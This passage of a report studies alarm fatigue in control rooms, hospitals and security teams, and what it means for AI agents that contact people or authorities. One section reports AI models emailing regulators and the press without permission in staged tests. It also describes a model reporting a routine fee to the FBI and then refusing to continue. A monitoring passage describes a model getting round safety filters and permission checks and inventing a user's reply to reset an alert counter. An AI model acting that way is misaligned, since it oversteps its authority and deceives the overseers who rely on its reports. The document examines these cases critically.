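Colcombe's results with alerts about aircraft conflicts were less encouraging. People did worse at their other tasks when the aid gave more false alarms, and showing how likely each conflict was did not offset this. Alerts that used sound also quickly drew attention away from the other tasks. Grading alarms can't prevent that if people have to be interrupted to learn the grade, so a low-grade alarm should probably appear silently on a list. Manzey and colleagues think the case for graded alarms is strongest where people have no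 other information to check.

Schuler compared people who were told how likely their alarms were to be true with people who had to learn this from experience. Those who were told adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster. The others saw the result of each trial and could learn the likelihood within the session. People can't learn it that quickly when real emergencies are months apart, so stating the likelihood might help more with rare dangers than it did in this experiment.

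The wording of a likelihood can greatly affect how well people understand it. Schuler recounts a 1998 experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians to work out the chance of disease after a positive test. The physicians were right in 10% of cases when the information was given as probabilities and 46% when it was given as counts of patients. An alert that reads "6 of the last 100 alerts like this were real" may therefore be easier to use than one that gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate, though the physicians were solving written problems, not making decisions in seconds as an operator might.

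### People who oversee AI agents

Developers of AI agents expect a similar problem with requests for approval, where users get used to confirmation prompts and start to approve actions without examining them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both described this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. This is the companies' judgement rather than a measurement.

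Recent experiments with people have mostly studied how to present an agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin et al. (2026) ran three user studies with an agent that operates a computer, and tested a new display of its steps. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better. Faster reviews would shorten a queue, but the added confidence is less desirable because people who are sure of a wrong answer have little reason to recheck it.

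In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight online tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's agent Operator on eight others. Participants did not know the study was about dark patterns, which are designs that push users into choices they didn't intend. To oversee the agent, they watched a video of it working and could pause the video where the real agent would have asked for confirmation. Letting the video run counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. With that default, someone who has stopped paying attention looks the same as someone who has checked each step and agrees.

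*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a fixed set of 18 agent actions, 11 that the task required and 7 that went too far. Using the same set throughout is a good way to compare methods of giving permission, but it doesn't show what would happen with 180 actions.

None of these experiments measures a fatigue curve, which shows how a reviewer's accuracy changes as the number of reviews grows. Sessions with eight tasks or 18 actions are probably too short to show one, and even Turan's simulated reviewer begins to tire only after 25 reviews. A suitable experiment would randomly assign people different numbers of requests, place the same dangerous actions early for some and late for others, and compare how many they catch.

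*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes other signs of failing oversight that a company could track in daily use. Reviews may become shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The first sign is ambiguous, because a reviewer who has learned to recognise harmless requests will also approve them faster. To tell this skill from failing oversight, a company would have to insert requests it knows are dangerous and see whether reviewers still reject them.

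### From a short session to a working week

Manzey and colleagues assigned students to groups at random and changed only how many containers were faulty. They can therefore attribute the differences between groups to the alarms, which nobody can do with confidence from the records of five control centres. But both Manzey's and Dixon's teams had to fit many events into a short session. Even in the plant with the fewest faults, about one container in 19 was faulty, so at six containers a minute a real fault came roughly every three minutes. A person who checks possible gun sightings from school cameras may wait months for a real gun.

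The students also knew unusually well how accurate their alarms were. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the response was right. Manzey and colleagues gave feedback during practice and then told students the alarm's exact error rates. At work, someone who ignores an alarm may never learn whether it was real. This could weaken the cry-wolf effect, because people don't discover how unreliable the alarm is, or prolong it, because people who wrongly stop responding aren't corrected.

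Students who made mistakes in the simulated plant lost a few points towards a bonus of at most €15. Real operators have more at stake, which might make them check more carefully, but they also have to keep checking for much longer. The students who examined one false alarm after another did so for about half an hour, and might well have given up if the task had lasted a week.

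## Tests of when AI models contact people or authorities

In those experiments, the students received alarms that a designer had already decided to send, but an AI agent can decide for itself whether to send one. Since 2025, developers and independent programmers have tested how models make this decision, usually by giving a model an email account and evidence of a crime.

### Reporting fraud at an invented company

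Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on the model's tests and risks, includes a transcript in which the model reported a simulated drug company to the authorities. The model was working as an information assistant at the company, and its instructions told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. While answering a simulated user's simple, loosely related question, it found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. Before the user could intervene, it emailed the US drug regulator and a government inspector general, copying the financial regulator and the news outlet ProPublica.

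The system card's count of such behaviour includes more than outside contact. An auditing program built on Claude held 414 conversations with each model, based on 207 written instructions. A classifier then looked for surprising high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. It found 58 cases for Claude Opus 4 (14%), 36 for Claude Sonnet 4, and 42 and 45 for two older models. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on a largely arbitrary choice of instructions, since a model can report wrongdoing only in a scenario that contains some. The 14% is therefore useful for comparing models but is a poor guide to how often a customer would see such an action.

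The developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench, a similar test for models from several companies. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) describes the set-up and a partial rerun. The model acts as an internal auditing tool at an invented company, Veridian Healthcare, and has a log writer and an email client. Its instructions state that nobody will monitor its outputs, and a bolder version of them includes the passage about conscience from Anthropic's test. The model then reads four documents about concealed deaths in a drug trial. Another model checks the logs for attempts to contact a government agency or the media, and does not count emails to the company's own compliance staff.

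In the bold version with email, models contacted the government in 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9%. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2 Flash and Grok 3 mini contacted the government every time, Qwen 3 32B about 45% of the time and o4-mini just over 25%. Claude Opus 4 also contacted the media in 80% of runs. Willison does not give the number of runs. According to Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds*, Grok 4 contacted the government in 100% of runs and the media in 80% in July 2025. Neowin also lists Grok 3 mini among the models least likely to report, which suggests that the ranking varies with the version of the test.

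The emails from Willison's own runs would have been hard for an agency to use. Claude Opus 4 sent the drug regulator an email reporting more than 102 serious adverse events and at least 12 deaths. Given the same four documents, o4-mini sent the company's lawyers an email reporting 85 events and 7 deaths. Both sets of figures may come from the documents, which could describe different stages of the trial, but a recipient of either email would have to work that out without being able to question the model that sent it.

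Willison calls the behaviour play-acting and attributes it to the passage telling the model to act boldly. This is mostly right, since the behaviour disappears when the instructions and documents are more like ordinary office material, and the models identify these prompts as tests when asked. But Anthropic saw similar, somewhat less extreme actions after subtler instructions, so a company can't rely on avoiding one phrase to prevent them.

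### A two-dollar fee

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models by having them run a simulated vending machine. It gave each model $500, charged it $2 a day, and let it search the web, send emails and instruct a second program that stocked the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and nobody had told it to act boldly.

In one of its five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed an order had arrived on the morning it was due, although the goods could arrive later that day. The stocking program then reported errors because there was nothing to stock. The model also misread the rules, taking ten days without sales to mean failure. It emailed an executive team that didn't exist and then declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it reported "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI's internet crime centre. It later claimed that $24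 had been stolen and refused to continue, saying the matter now belonged to the police.

Both p and B in the threshold formula were tiny, because the fee was almost certainly legitimate and even a real theft of $24 would hardly justify an investigator's time. Checking the inventory more carefully would have prevented the episode.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake with a supplier. It checked the inventory once, before the goods arrived, and then emailed the supplier every day to demand a refund. The deadlines in its legal threats shrank from 30 days to one second. A limit on messages to one recipient would have blocked most of these emails without losing information, because the complaint never changed.

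These models are old, and later vending tests examine other questions. *AutoVend* (2026) measures how well agents manage stock across many machines, and four of the five agents did worse than a simple rule-based program. It does not measure whether they would write to the FBI, but it shows that agents still make many business mistakes that could lead to a needless report.

### What staged tests miss

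By September 2026 the behavioural audit had grown tenfold. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (two versions of one model with different safeguards), an investigator program held about 4,100 sessions with each model compared. The scenarios came from about 2,100 descriptions, and some sessions used real tools on isolated computers. A judge model scored each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. As in 2025, the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

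Anthropic says a model may behave differently in use than in the audit because simulated scenarios are distributed differently from real ones, flaws in the isolated computers can reveal that it is being tested, and the audit covers very long sessions and teams of agents less thoroughly. The audit could also miss rare behaviour. If a model contacted no outsiders in any of 4,100 sessions, its true rate in such sessions could still be as high as about 1 in 1,400, at 95% confidence. At that rate, ten million sessions a day would produce more than 7,000 reports a day. The real figure would probably be much lower, since most sessions contain nothing to report, but the test couldn't prove that.

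A staged test also reveals only the kinds of failure its designers thought to include. A test about corporate fraud, for example, would not have predicted the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Monitoring real use complements such tests. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models, and in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the new model got round a safety filter or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, or started helper agents with permission checks turned off. In a rarer case, someone had asked the model to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. The model claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had praised it, and it reset the counter. If such a counter were used to trigger a page to the next person, the invented reply would have prevented the page, and a test that counts only needless emails would not have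 detected the failure.

### Asking the user at the right time

A question to the user has much smaller downsides than a report to the police, so the formula gives it a much lower threshold. But some model families include both models that readily emailed regulators in staged tests and models that often fail to ask their users anything. Although the tests differ too much to compare directly, designers can't assume that a model will contact people more readily when the downsides are smaller.

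In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 programming and database tasks with essential information removed or obscured. Each task has three to five of these gaps, 1,131 in all. For example, a request might ask for "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The researchers made sure that an agent could neither look up the missing information nor guess it. A question counts as right if it targets one of the gaps. They measure recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about successfully, and precision, the share of its questions that are right.

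| Model | Recall, database tasks | Precision, database tasks | Recall, software tasks | Precision, software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

Every model missed at least 39% of the gaps, and between 43% and 74% of the questions they asked were unnecessary. The models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for it. On software tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. Part of the drop occurs because the chances of missing a gap add up over a task. An agent that spots 61% of gaps, each independently, will spot all four in a task only about 14% of the time.

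Most gaps became visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the task description but could not open the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Making an agent ask all its questions at the start would therefore spare the user interruptions but prevent most of the useful questions.

The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. If a task has five gaps in its instructions, an agent that finds four by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%. The score weights recall and precision equally, regardless of how much a question disrupts the user or how much harm a mistake does. The simulated user is a language model that always has the answer and shows no fatigue. Because every task contains gaps, the test can't measure how often an agent would ask unnecessary questions when its instructions are complete.

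*iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone, uses a different criterion for when a question is necessary. The agent can find some missing details in the user's history, so it needs to ask only for those that the user alone knows. The best agent asked for 44.3% of them. This result dates from October 2026, so the tendency to ask too little seems to have persisted in models later than those Trinh and colleagues tested in the spring.

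Whether a model's stated confidence predicts its errors depends on the model. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without noticing a gap in their knowledge, so their confidence gave no warning. Claude Opus 4.6 often gave a warning in its written reasoning. In 45% of the failures classed as alignment problems, it recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A monitor that reads the reasoning could ask the user a question when the model admits it is stuck, but this would help little with the GPT models. Shaikh leaves open whether the uncertainty signals that current models produce as they write are calibrated well enough for deciding when to hand over a task.

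Training can improve these habits. Trinh and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 points for each question that hit a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Under these two terms alone, asking a question raises the expected reward if it is more than 25% likely to hit a gap. A further reward for covering more gaps lowers that threshold. The model's recall and precision both rose on new tasks, and a model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about software. A developer could therefore set the threshold by choosing the rewards, though the threshold here was not based on any measurement of how much a question burdens a person.

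### The same mistake in thousands of copies

An accountant who mistakes a routine fee for theft sends the police one mistaken report, but many copies of an AI model can make the same mistake at once. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model keep the books of 10,000 shops, and the bank renames a fee overnight. If a fifth of the copies mistake the fee for theft and report it, 2,000 reports arrive the next morning. Ordinary deduplication would not merge them, because each names a different victim. The receiver would need to know which model sent them, and cap or group the reports by model.

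When copies of an AI model read the same file in the same way, their reports add little evidence beyond the first. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a crime has taken place, and that one report multiplies the odds by ten. The probability rises to about 9%. Three independent reports would raise it to 91%, but three reports from such copies leave it near 9%. Police who treat the second and third reports as corroboration will badly overestimate the probability of a crime.

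Some evidence suggests that models share mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro all treated deliveries as complete too early, although they came from three companies and reacted differently to the resulting trouble. Trinh and colleagues found that each model family kept its own pattern of failure across database and software tasks. But copies with the same weights, the numbers that define a trained model, can still behave differently. Three of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five vending runs increased its net worth, and only one ended with the model contacting the FBI. The danger of shared mistakes is greatest when a situation triggers the same response nearly every time, as the SnitchBench documents did for some models. A correction to a model also reaches every copy, whereas accountants have to be corrected individually.

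### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes how the model should behave. It accepts in principle that an AI could report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission after exhausting other options. For now, it tells Claude to treat this as basically ruled out, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for such reports. Claude can instead object in the conversation, suggest an alternative, ask for authorisation or refuse to take part. It can also use a reporting channel that an authorised person has opened for that kind of concern. When a life is at risk, it should point the user to emergency services so that a person contacts them.

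OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, reaches a similar result for a different reason. The 2025 version forbids models to pursue goals of their own beyond their instructions, such as acting as an enforcer of law or morality, including by whistleblowing. OpenAI still refers some users to the police, but its staff make that decision. Anthropic's rule could loosen as judgement and institutions improve, but better judgement alone would not change OpenAI's rule, because it concerns whose goals a model may pursue.

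A rule that depends on permission works only as well as the model can check that permission. In the September 2026 audit, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation for harmful actions more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. Someone could exploit the same weakness by falsely telling an agent that the company wants all such findings sent to a certain address.

### Should a model ever report without permission?

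In *Claude 4 You*, the commentator thezvi argues that a model should not alert the authorities, however suspicious its user looks. The Vending-Bench episode supports this view because it shows that a model can misjudge a situation. An agent that sees only a few documents also can't tell a fraud from a training exercise or a draft that lawyers have already rejected, whereas an employee could ask colleagues. Users would also have good reason to keep sensitive files away from an assistant that might forward them.

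The argument against a ban is that some harms are large enough to justify reporting even when most reports would be false. One email in Willison's test described a fraud that put 50,000 to 100,000 patients at risk. Suppose that stopping such a fraud is worth 100,000 units, a false report does 500 units of harm to innocent people, and handling it takes work equivalent to another 5. The threshold for reporting is then about 0.5%. Suppose also that agents work ten million sessions a day, of which 100 contain documents that look like a deadly cover-up and one of those is real. Precision would be 1%, which is above the threshold, so reporting all 100 would be justified under the formula.

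But that precision would not last once people knew that agents reported what they read, because anyone with a grudge could plant a forged memo where a rival's agent would find it. If 1,000 forgeries a day joined the 100 other reports, precision would fall below 0.1% and the reports would no longer be worth sending. Human tip lines also receive malicious reports but still catch criminals, partly because an investigator can call the informant back and judge whether the story is credible. A model's session may have ended by then, and a new copy would have only the information in the file.

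Internal channels address some of these objections, and o4-mini used one in Willison's run by writing to the compliance and legal departments. But they fail when the company's leaders are the wrongdoers, as in both staged frauds. Refusing to help doesn't protect the patients either, if an employee can finish the job by hand. A ban also produces a correlated error, because if every copy of a model stays silent, a fraud that thousands of them could recognise goes unreported everywhere.

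Companies could authorise a channel in advance that ends with someone outside management, such as an external auditor, who reads each report before it goes any further. The threshold for reporting could then be low, because a false alarm would take up some of the auditor's time without bringing in the police. A cap on the total reports from all copies of a model would limit the harm if they all made the same mistake. Such a channel would depend on the company's consent, so the firms with the most to hide would be the least likely to open one, and only a law could make them. But it would show how many of a model's reports turn out to be true, which no staged test has yet done. Without that count, neither side of the debate can tell whether a model's judgement has become good enough. Banning these reports until there are institutions to handle them also gives people little reason to build those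 institutions.

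## Alarm records from control rooms, hospitals and on-call engineers

AI agents have been able to contact people for only a few years, but refineries and hospitals have decades of experience with heavy alarm traffic. The best-known industrial case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A thunderstorm disturbed the plant that morning, and a valve stayed shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not drain, then overflowed into the pipes that carry waste gas to the flare. About five hours after the storm, one of those pipes broke, and some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

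In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Even if each alarm took only 10 seconds to handle, the two of them could have dealt with fewer than half. To find the fault, they needed to notice that more was flowing into the vessel than out of it, but the report notes that their screens gave no overview of the process. HSE concluded that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also blamed poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had assessed for safety, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. With several causes, it is impossible to say whether fewer alarms would have prevented the explosion.

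### Limits for control rooms

Industry later adopted numerical limits on alarms. The main documents are a guide from EEMUA, a British association of companies that run industrial plants, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682. EEMUA's guide, Publication 191, is now in its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the British version of IEC 62682 as good practice. Emerson, which sells control systems, gives these typical figures for one operator:

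| Measure | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | more than 3 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 | more than 10 |
| Share of time in flood | under 1% | over 5% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | about 5% | over 15% |
| Share of alarms with medium priority | about 15% | over 25% |
| Share of alarms with low priority | about 80% | under 50% |

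In an example from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, an alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. The gap between the two thresholds, another use of hysteresis, stops one long flood from counting as several short ones.

A plant needs limits on both peak and average alarm rates. Suppose a plant has 275 alarms in 11 minutes and none for the rest of the day. It meets the target for the average, which works out at fewer than 288 a day. If the rest of the month is quiet, it also spends far less than 1% of its time in flood. Only the cap of ten alarms in any 10-minute period would show a problem.

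There is little evidence for the exact figures. EEMUA's early guidance drew on a survey of control rooms that Bransby and Jenkinson carried out for HSE in the 1990s. A survey can show how many alarms operators find manageable, but not how many real problems they miss at each alarm rate. Measuring missed problems would require an experiment with experienced operators over many shifts.

Queueing theory gives a rough check on these limits. If an alarm takes 3 minutes to handle, two alarms per 10 minutes keep the operator busy 60% of the time, and the M/M/1 formula gives an average wait of 4.5 minutes. At three per 10 minutes, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 27 minutes. The target and the action level are therefore sensible for 3-minute alarms. If an alarm takes 30 seconds, the same limits are needlessly strict. If it takes 10 minutes, the operator can't keep up even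 at the target rate. Anyone who applies these figures to the reviewers of an AI system should first measure how long a review takes.

Plants also have trouble keeping to the intended mix of alarm priorities. In a thesis, Hills compared alarm data from two companies with the three documents and found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended level. If that level is 5%, then 25–30% of alarms had high priority. An engineer who adds an alarm has an obvious reason to rate it as important, and is little affected when operators can no longer tell which alarms are urgent.

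### What the hospital counts measure

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse with two patients would hear about 16 an hour. That is above the target for a control-room operator (12 an hour) and just below the level that requires action (18). The nurse also has to give medicines, move patients and talk to families.

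Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms of six kinds, all for heart rhythm, and judged 88.8% false. They did not check alarms for blood pressure, breathing or oxygen, though the figure is often quoted as if it covered every alarm in the hospital. The share of false alarms also varied widely between the six kinds. About 97% of alarms for a slow rhythm from the heart's lower chambers were false, compared with 32% of those for ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes. Applying the overall rate to every heart alarm would therefore greatly overstate how often the most dangerous one is false.

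One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. This patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the monitor's channels, so the software repeatedly signaled that the heart had paused or stopped, although it could have used another channel that showed the beats clearly. The hospital could have prevented a large share of the alarms by fixing this one patient's monitoring. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too, so the general finding doesn't depend on this patient.

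Another patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, and the alarm limit was 130. The monitor raised 211 alarms an hour for six days. These alarms were correct, but the staff already knew what they reported. Raising the limit to 150 and turning the rhythm alarm into a silent message would have stopped most of them, but nobody did so. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, which also covers 461 patients in five units with 77 beds, found that staff had changed the limits for only 51% of patients with heart-rate alarms. The first change came after a median of 17.9 hours. The upper limit typically moved by only 5 beats a minute, and the number of alarms did not fall.

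An alarm can also be correct and still need no response. Drew and colleagues confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Treatment guidelines call for action only if the rhythm lasts 30 seconds or more, and just 12 of the 168 episodes did. A 30-second delay timer would have removed 93% of these alarms. But all 12 long episodes were life-threatening, and the timer would have delayed the alarm for each by half a minute. Drew and colleagues called that too extreme and preferred a 10-second delay, which would have removed 85% of the alarms and let the alarm sound 20 seconds sooner in an emergency.

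Models that predict an illness are meant to warn staff earlier than a bedside monitor can, but they have the same problem with rare events. The best-known example is a model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis. If it had flagged patients at random, 7% of them would have had sepsis, which is more than half the model's rate. These figures describe an older version of the model, which Epic has since revised.

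Newer devices have not eliminated the alarm load. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of sensors that patients wear, found 48 studies that looked at alerts. The effects were mainly negative in 30 of them, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. In some hospitals, staff deliberately switched alarms off because they knew from experience that they could not keep up. This tally gives a small interview study the same weight as a large trial, so it is better evidence that the problem is common than of how large it is.

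### Security teams

Computer security teams receive far more alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 115 million network alerts that one security centre received over four years, an average of roughly 79,000 a day, or 55 a minute. Most needed no immediate response because they came from failed attacks or from legitimate activity that matched a detection rule.

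No team could read 55 alerts a minute, so this figure measures what the detectors produce rather than what people examine. The 187 alarms per hospital bed are closer to a measure of human workload because everyone nearby hears them, but nobody counted how many a nurse stopped to assess. The two figures therefore can't show whether security analysts have a harder job than nurses. A useful record for an AI monitor would include the number of flags raised, the number a person opened, and the minutes spent on each one opened.

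Alerts set off by innocent activity are like the alarms for short heart episodes. The detector correctly identified the pattern, so better detection of that pattern would not help. The team has to give the software more information about the setting, for instance that a certain administrator runs the suspicious-looking command every Monday.

### Do needless alarms slow people down?

High alarm counts alone don't prove alarm fatigue. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, by Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, used 210 hours of video of 36 nurses, filmed in patients' rooms at a children's hospital in 2012 and 2013. An alarm counted as needing action if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. By that standard, 87% of alarms about a patient's condition needed no action in intensive care, and 99% needed none on an ordinary ward.

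When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, nurses took longer to come the more needless alarms the patient had produced in the previous two hours. This is consistent with a cry-wolf effect, but also with other explanations. The study was too small to adjust for workload, and a nurse whose patients set off many alarms may have more to do. A nurse may also have learned that one restless child's monitor is usually wrong, and sensibly gone to another child first.

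In 2017 the same group published a larger study, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, or about 1 in 235, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. This time the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours was not associated with response time. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm and in 10.4 minutes to others. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, which more than doubles them over six hours.

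So the nurses were slow on average but fast when the type of alarm suggested real danger. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia likewise reports an average response time of seven minutes, but under one minute for alarms that needed action. The nurses were triaging alarms, much like the air traffic controllers who judged conflict alerts at a glance. The danger is an emergency that looks like a routine alarm. Even in this study, with 50 cases in 551 hours, there were few chances to observe one. The researchers suggest that months or years of needless alarms may matter more than the last two hours of them, but a study of single shifts could not detect such a long-term effect.

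### Reminders that doctors reject

Alerts in patient records leave a clearer trace than bedside alarms, because the doctor has to accept or dismiss them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. The software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, such as one to offer a flu vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

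Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations for such low rates. One is overload, in which people cannot pick out the useful alerts from too much information. The other is desensitisation, in which people stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. They need different remedies because a new design might restore attention to a familiar alert but would not reduce overload.

The results favoured the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not generally decline over time. Only acceptance of the flu reminder started high and then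 fell, probably because patients who came later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders are not many, and an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

If each extra reminder causes the 30% drop in the acceptance rate, adding reminders soon reduces the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician who sees two reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.4 per visit. A third reminder would lower the rate to 14% but raise the number accepted slightly, to 0.42. A fourth would lower the rate to 9.8% and the number accepted to 0.39. The median in the study was 3.2 reminders per visit, so many of these clinicians may already have been past the point where another reminder reduced the total.

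But the figure comes from comparing clinicians with one another, and those who see more reminders may differ in other ways. Rejections of repeated reminders are also hard to interpret. When clinicians had rejected a reminder the first time, they rejected 88% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 52% when they had accepted it the first time. A doctor who rejects the same reminder twice may be overloaded, or may have had a good reason both times. Ancker and colleagues could not check whether the rejections were correct, so acceptance is an imperfect measure of attention.

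The timing of alerts may matter as much as their number. Most of the reminders appeared when the clinician opened the patient's record. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismiss alerts that appear then because they have opened the record to do something else. They also wanted some alerts they did not have, such as a single message saying that all of a patient's blood tests were back. This is a reason to group alerts by the decision they support, as well as to send fewer.

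### Making a ward quieter

Boston Medical Center achieved the most striking reduction, in a project that Whalen and colleagues published in 2014. Before the project, a heart ward with 28 monitored patients had more than 12,500 audible alarms a day, or about 450 per patient, according to America's Essential Hospitals. *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*, published by ECRI, a non-profit that studies medical devices, explains why. Alarms for a fast or slow heart rate had the middle priority level, "warning", and stopped by themselves when the reading returned to normal. Nurses therefore tended to wait for them to stop, and because nobody had dealt with the cause, the alarms soon started again.

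The hospital decided that every audible alarm should require an immediate response. It turned some warnings into silent messages on the screen and raised others, including those for heart rate, to the highest level, "crisis". A crisis alarm kept sounding until a nurse looked at it. The nurse then had to help the patient or, if the alarm was needless, adjust the limits with a second nurse's agreement. The hospital also widened the standard heart rate limits from 50–120 to 45–130 beats a minute. It replaced patients' electrodes daily and trained expert users on the ward.

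Becker's Hospital Review reports that audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week in the two weeks before the change to 9,967 a week during the six-week trial. Part of this fall came from turning some warnings into silent messages, which aren't counted even if the patient's heart does exactly the same thing. Nurses still heard fewer alarms, and they said they felt less drained at the end of a shift. The most interesting part of the design is that raising an alarm's priority can reduce how often it sounds, because ignoring a badly set limit becomes more trouble than correcting it.

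These figures don't show how much each change contributed, because the hospital made all of them at once, on one ward, with no similar ward for comparison. The nurses also knew about the trial and may have adjusted limits more diligently than usual.

Boston had given crisis status to accelerated ventricular rhythm so that nurses would see each alarm as it occurred, but Drew and colleagues disagreed with this choice. In this rhythm the beats start in the heart's lower chambers, but at an ordinary rate of 50 to 100 a minute, and patients usually tolerate it well. Drew and colleagues saw no reason to interrupt staff for a rhythm that guidelines say not to treat, and their hospital made the alarm a silent message. They expected this to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, which is only about 1% of the audible alarms they had counted.

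Other attempts have been less successful. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes an intensive care unit that changed its standard alarm settings and gave nurses a training session. The targeted alarms became less frequent, but the researchers concluded that these measures were not enough to make alarm systems safe. They also had not checked whether patients were equally ill before and after the change, so the alarms could have fallen because the later patients were healthier.

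Changes in the patients can also hide an improvement. Drew and colleagues had suggested that monitors detect repeated alarms and prompt the nurse to consider changing the limit. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* evaluated software with a similar purpose, which made nurses aware of alarm trends. Medium-priority alarms for heart rate, breathing rate and arterial pressure decreased, but those for low oxygen did not. The second study period coincided with the peak of the influenza season, when more patients than usual may have been short of oxygen. The unit had also already lowered its oxygen limit and lengthened the alarm delay, so there may have been few avoidable low-oxygen alarms left.

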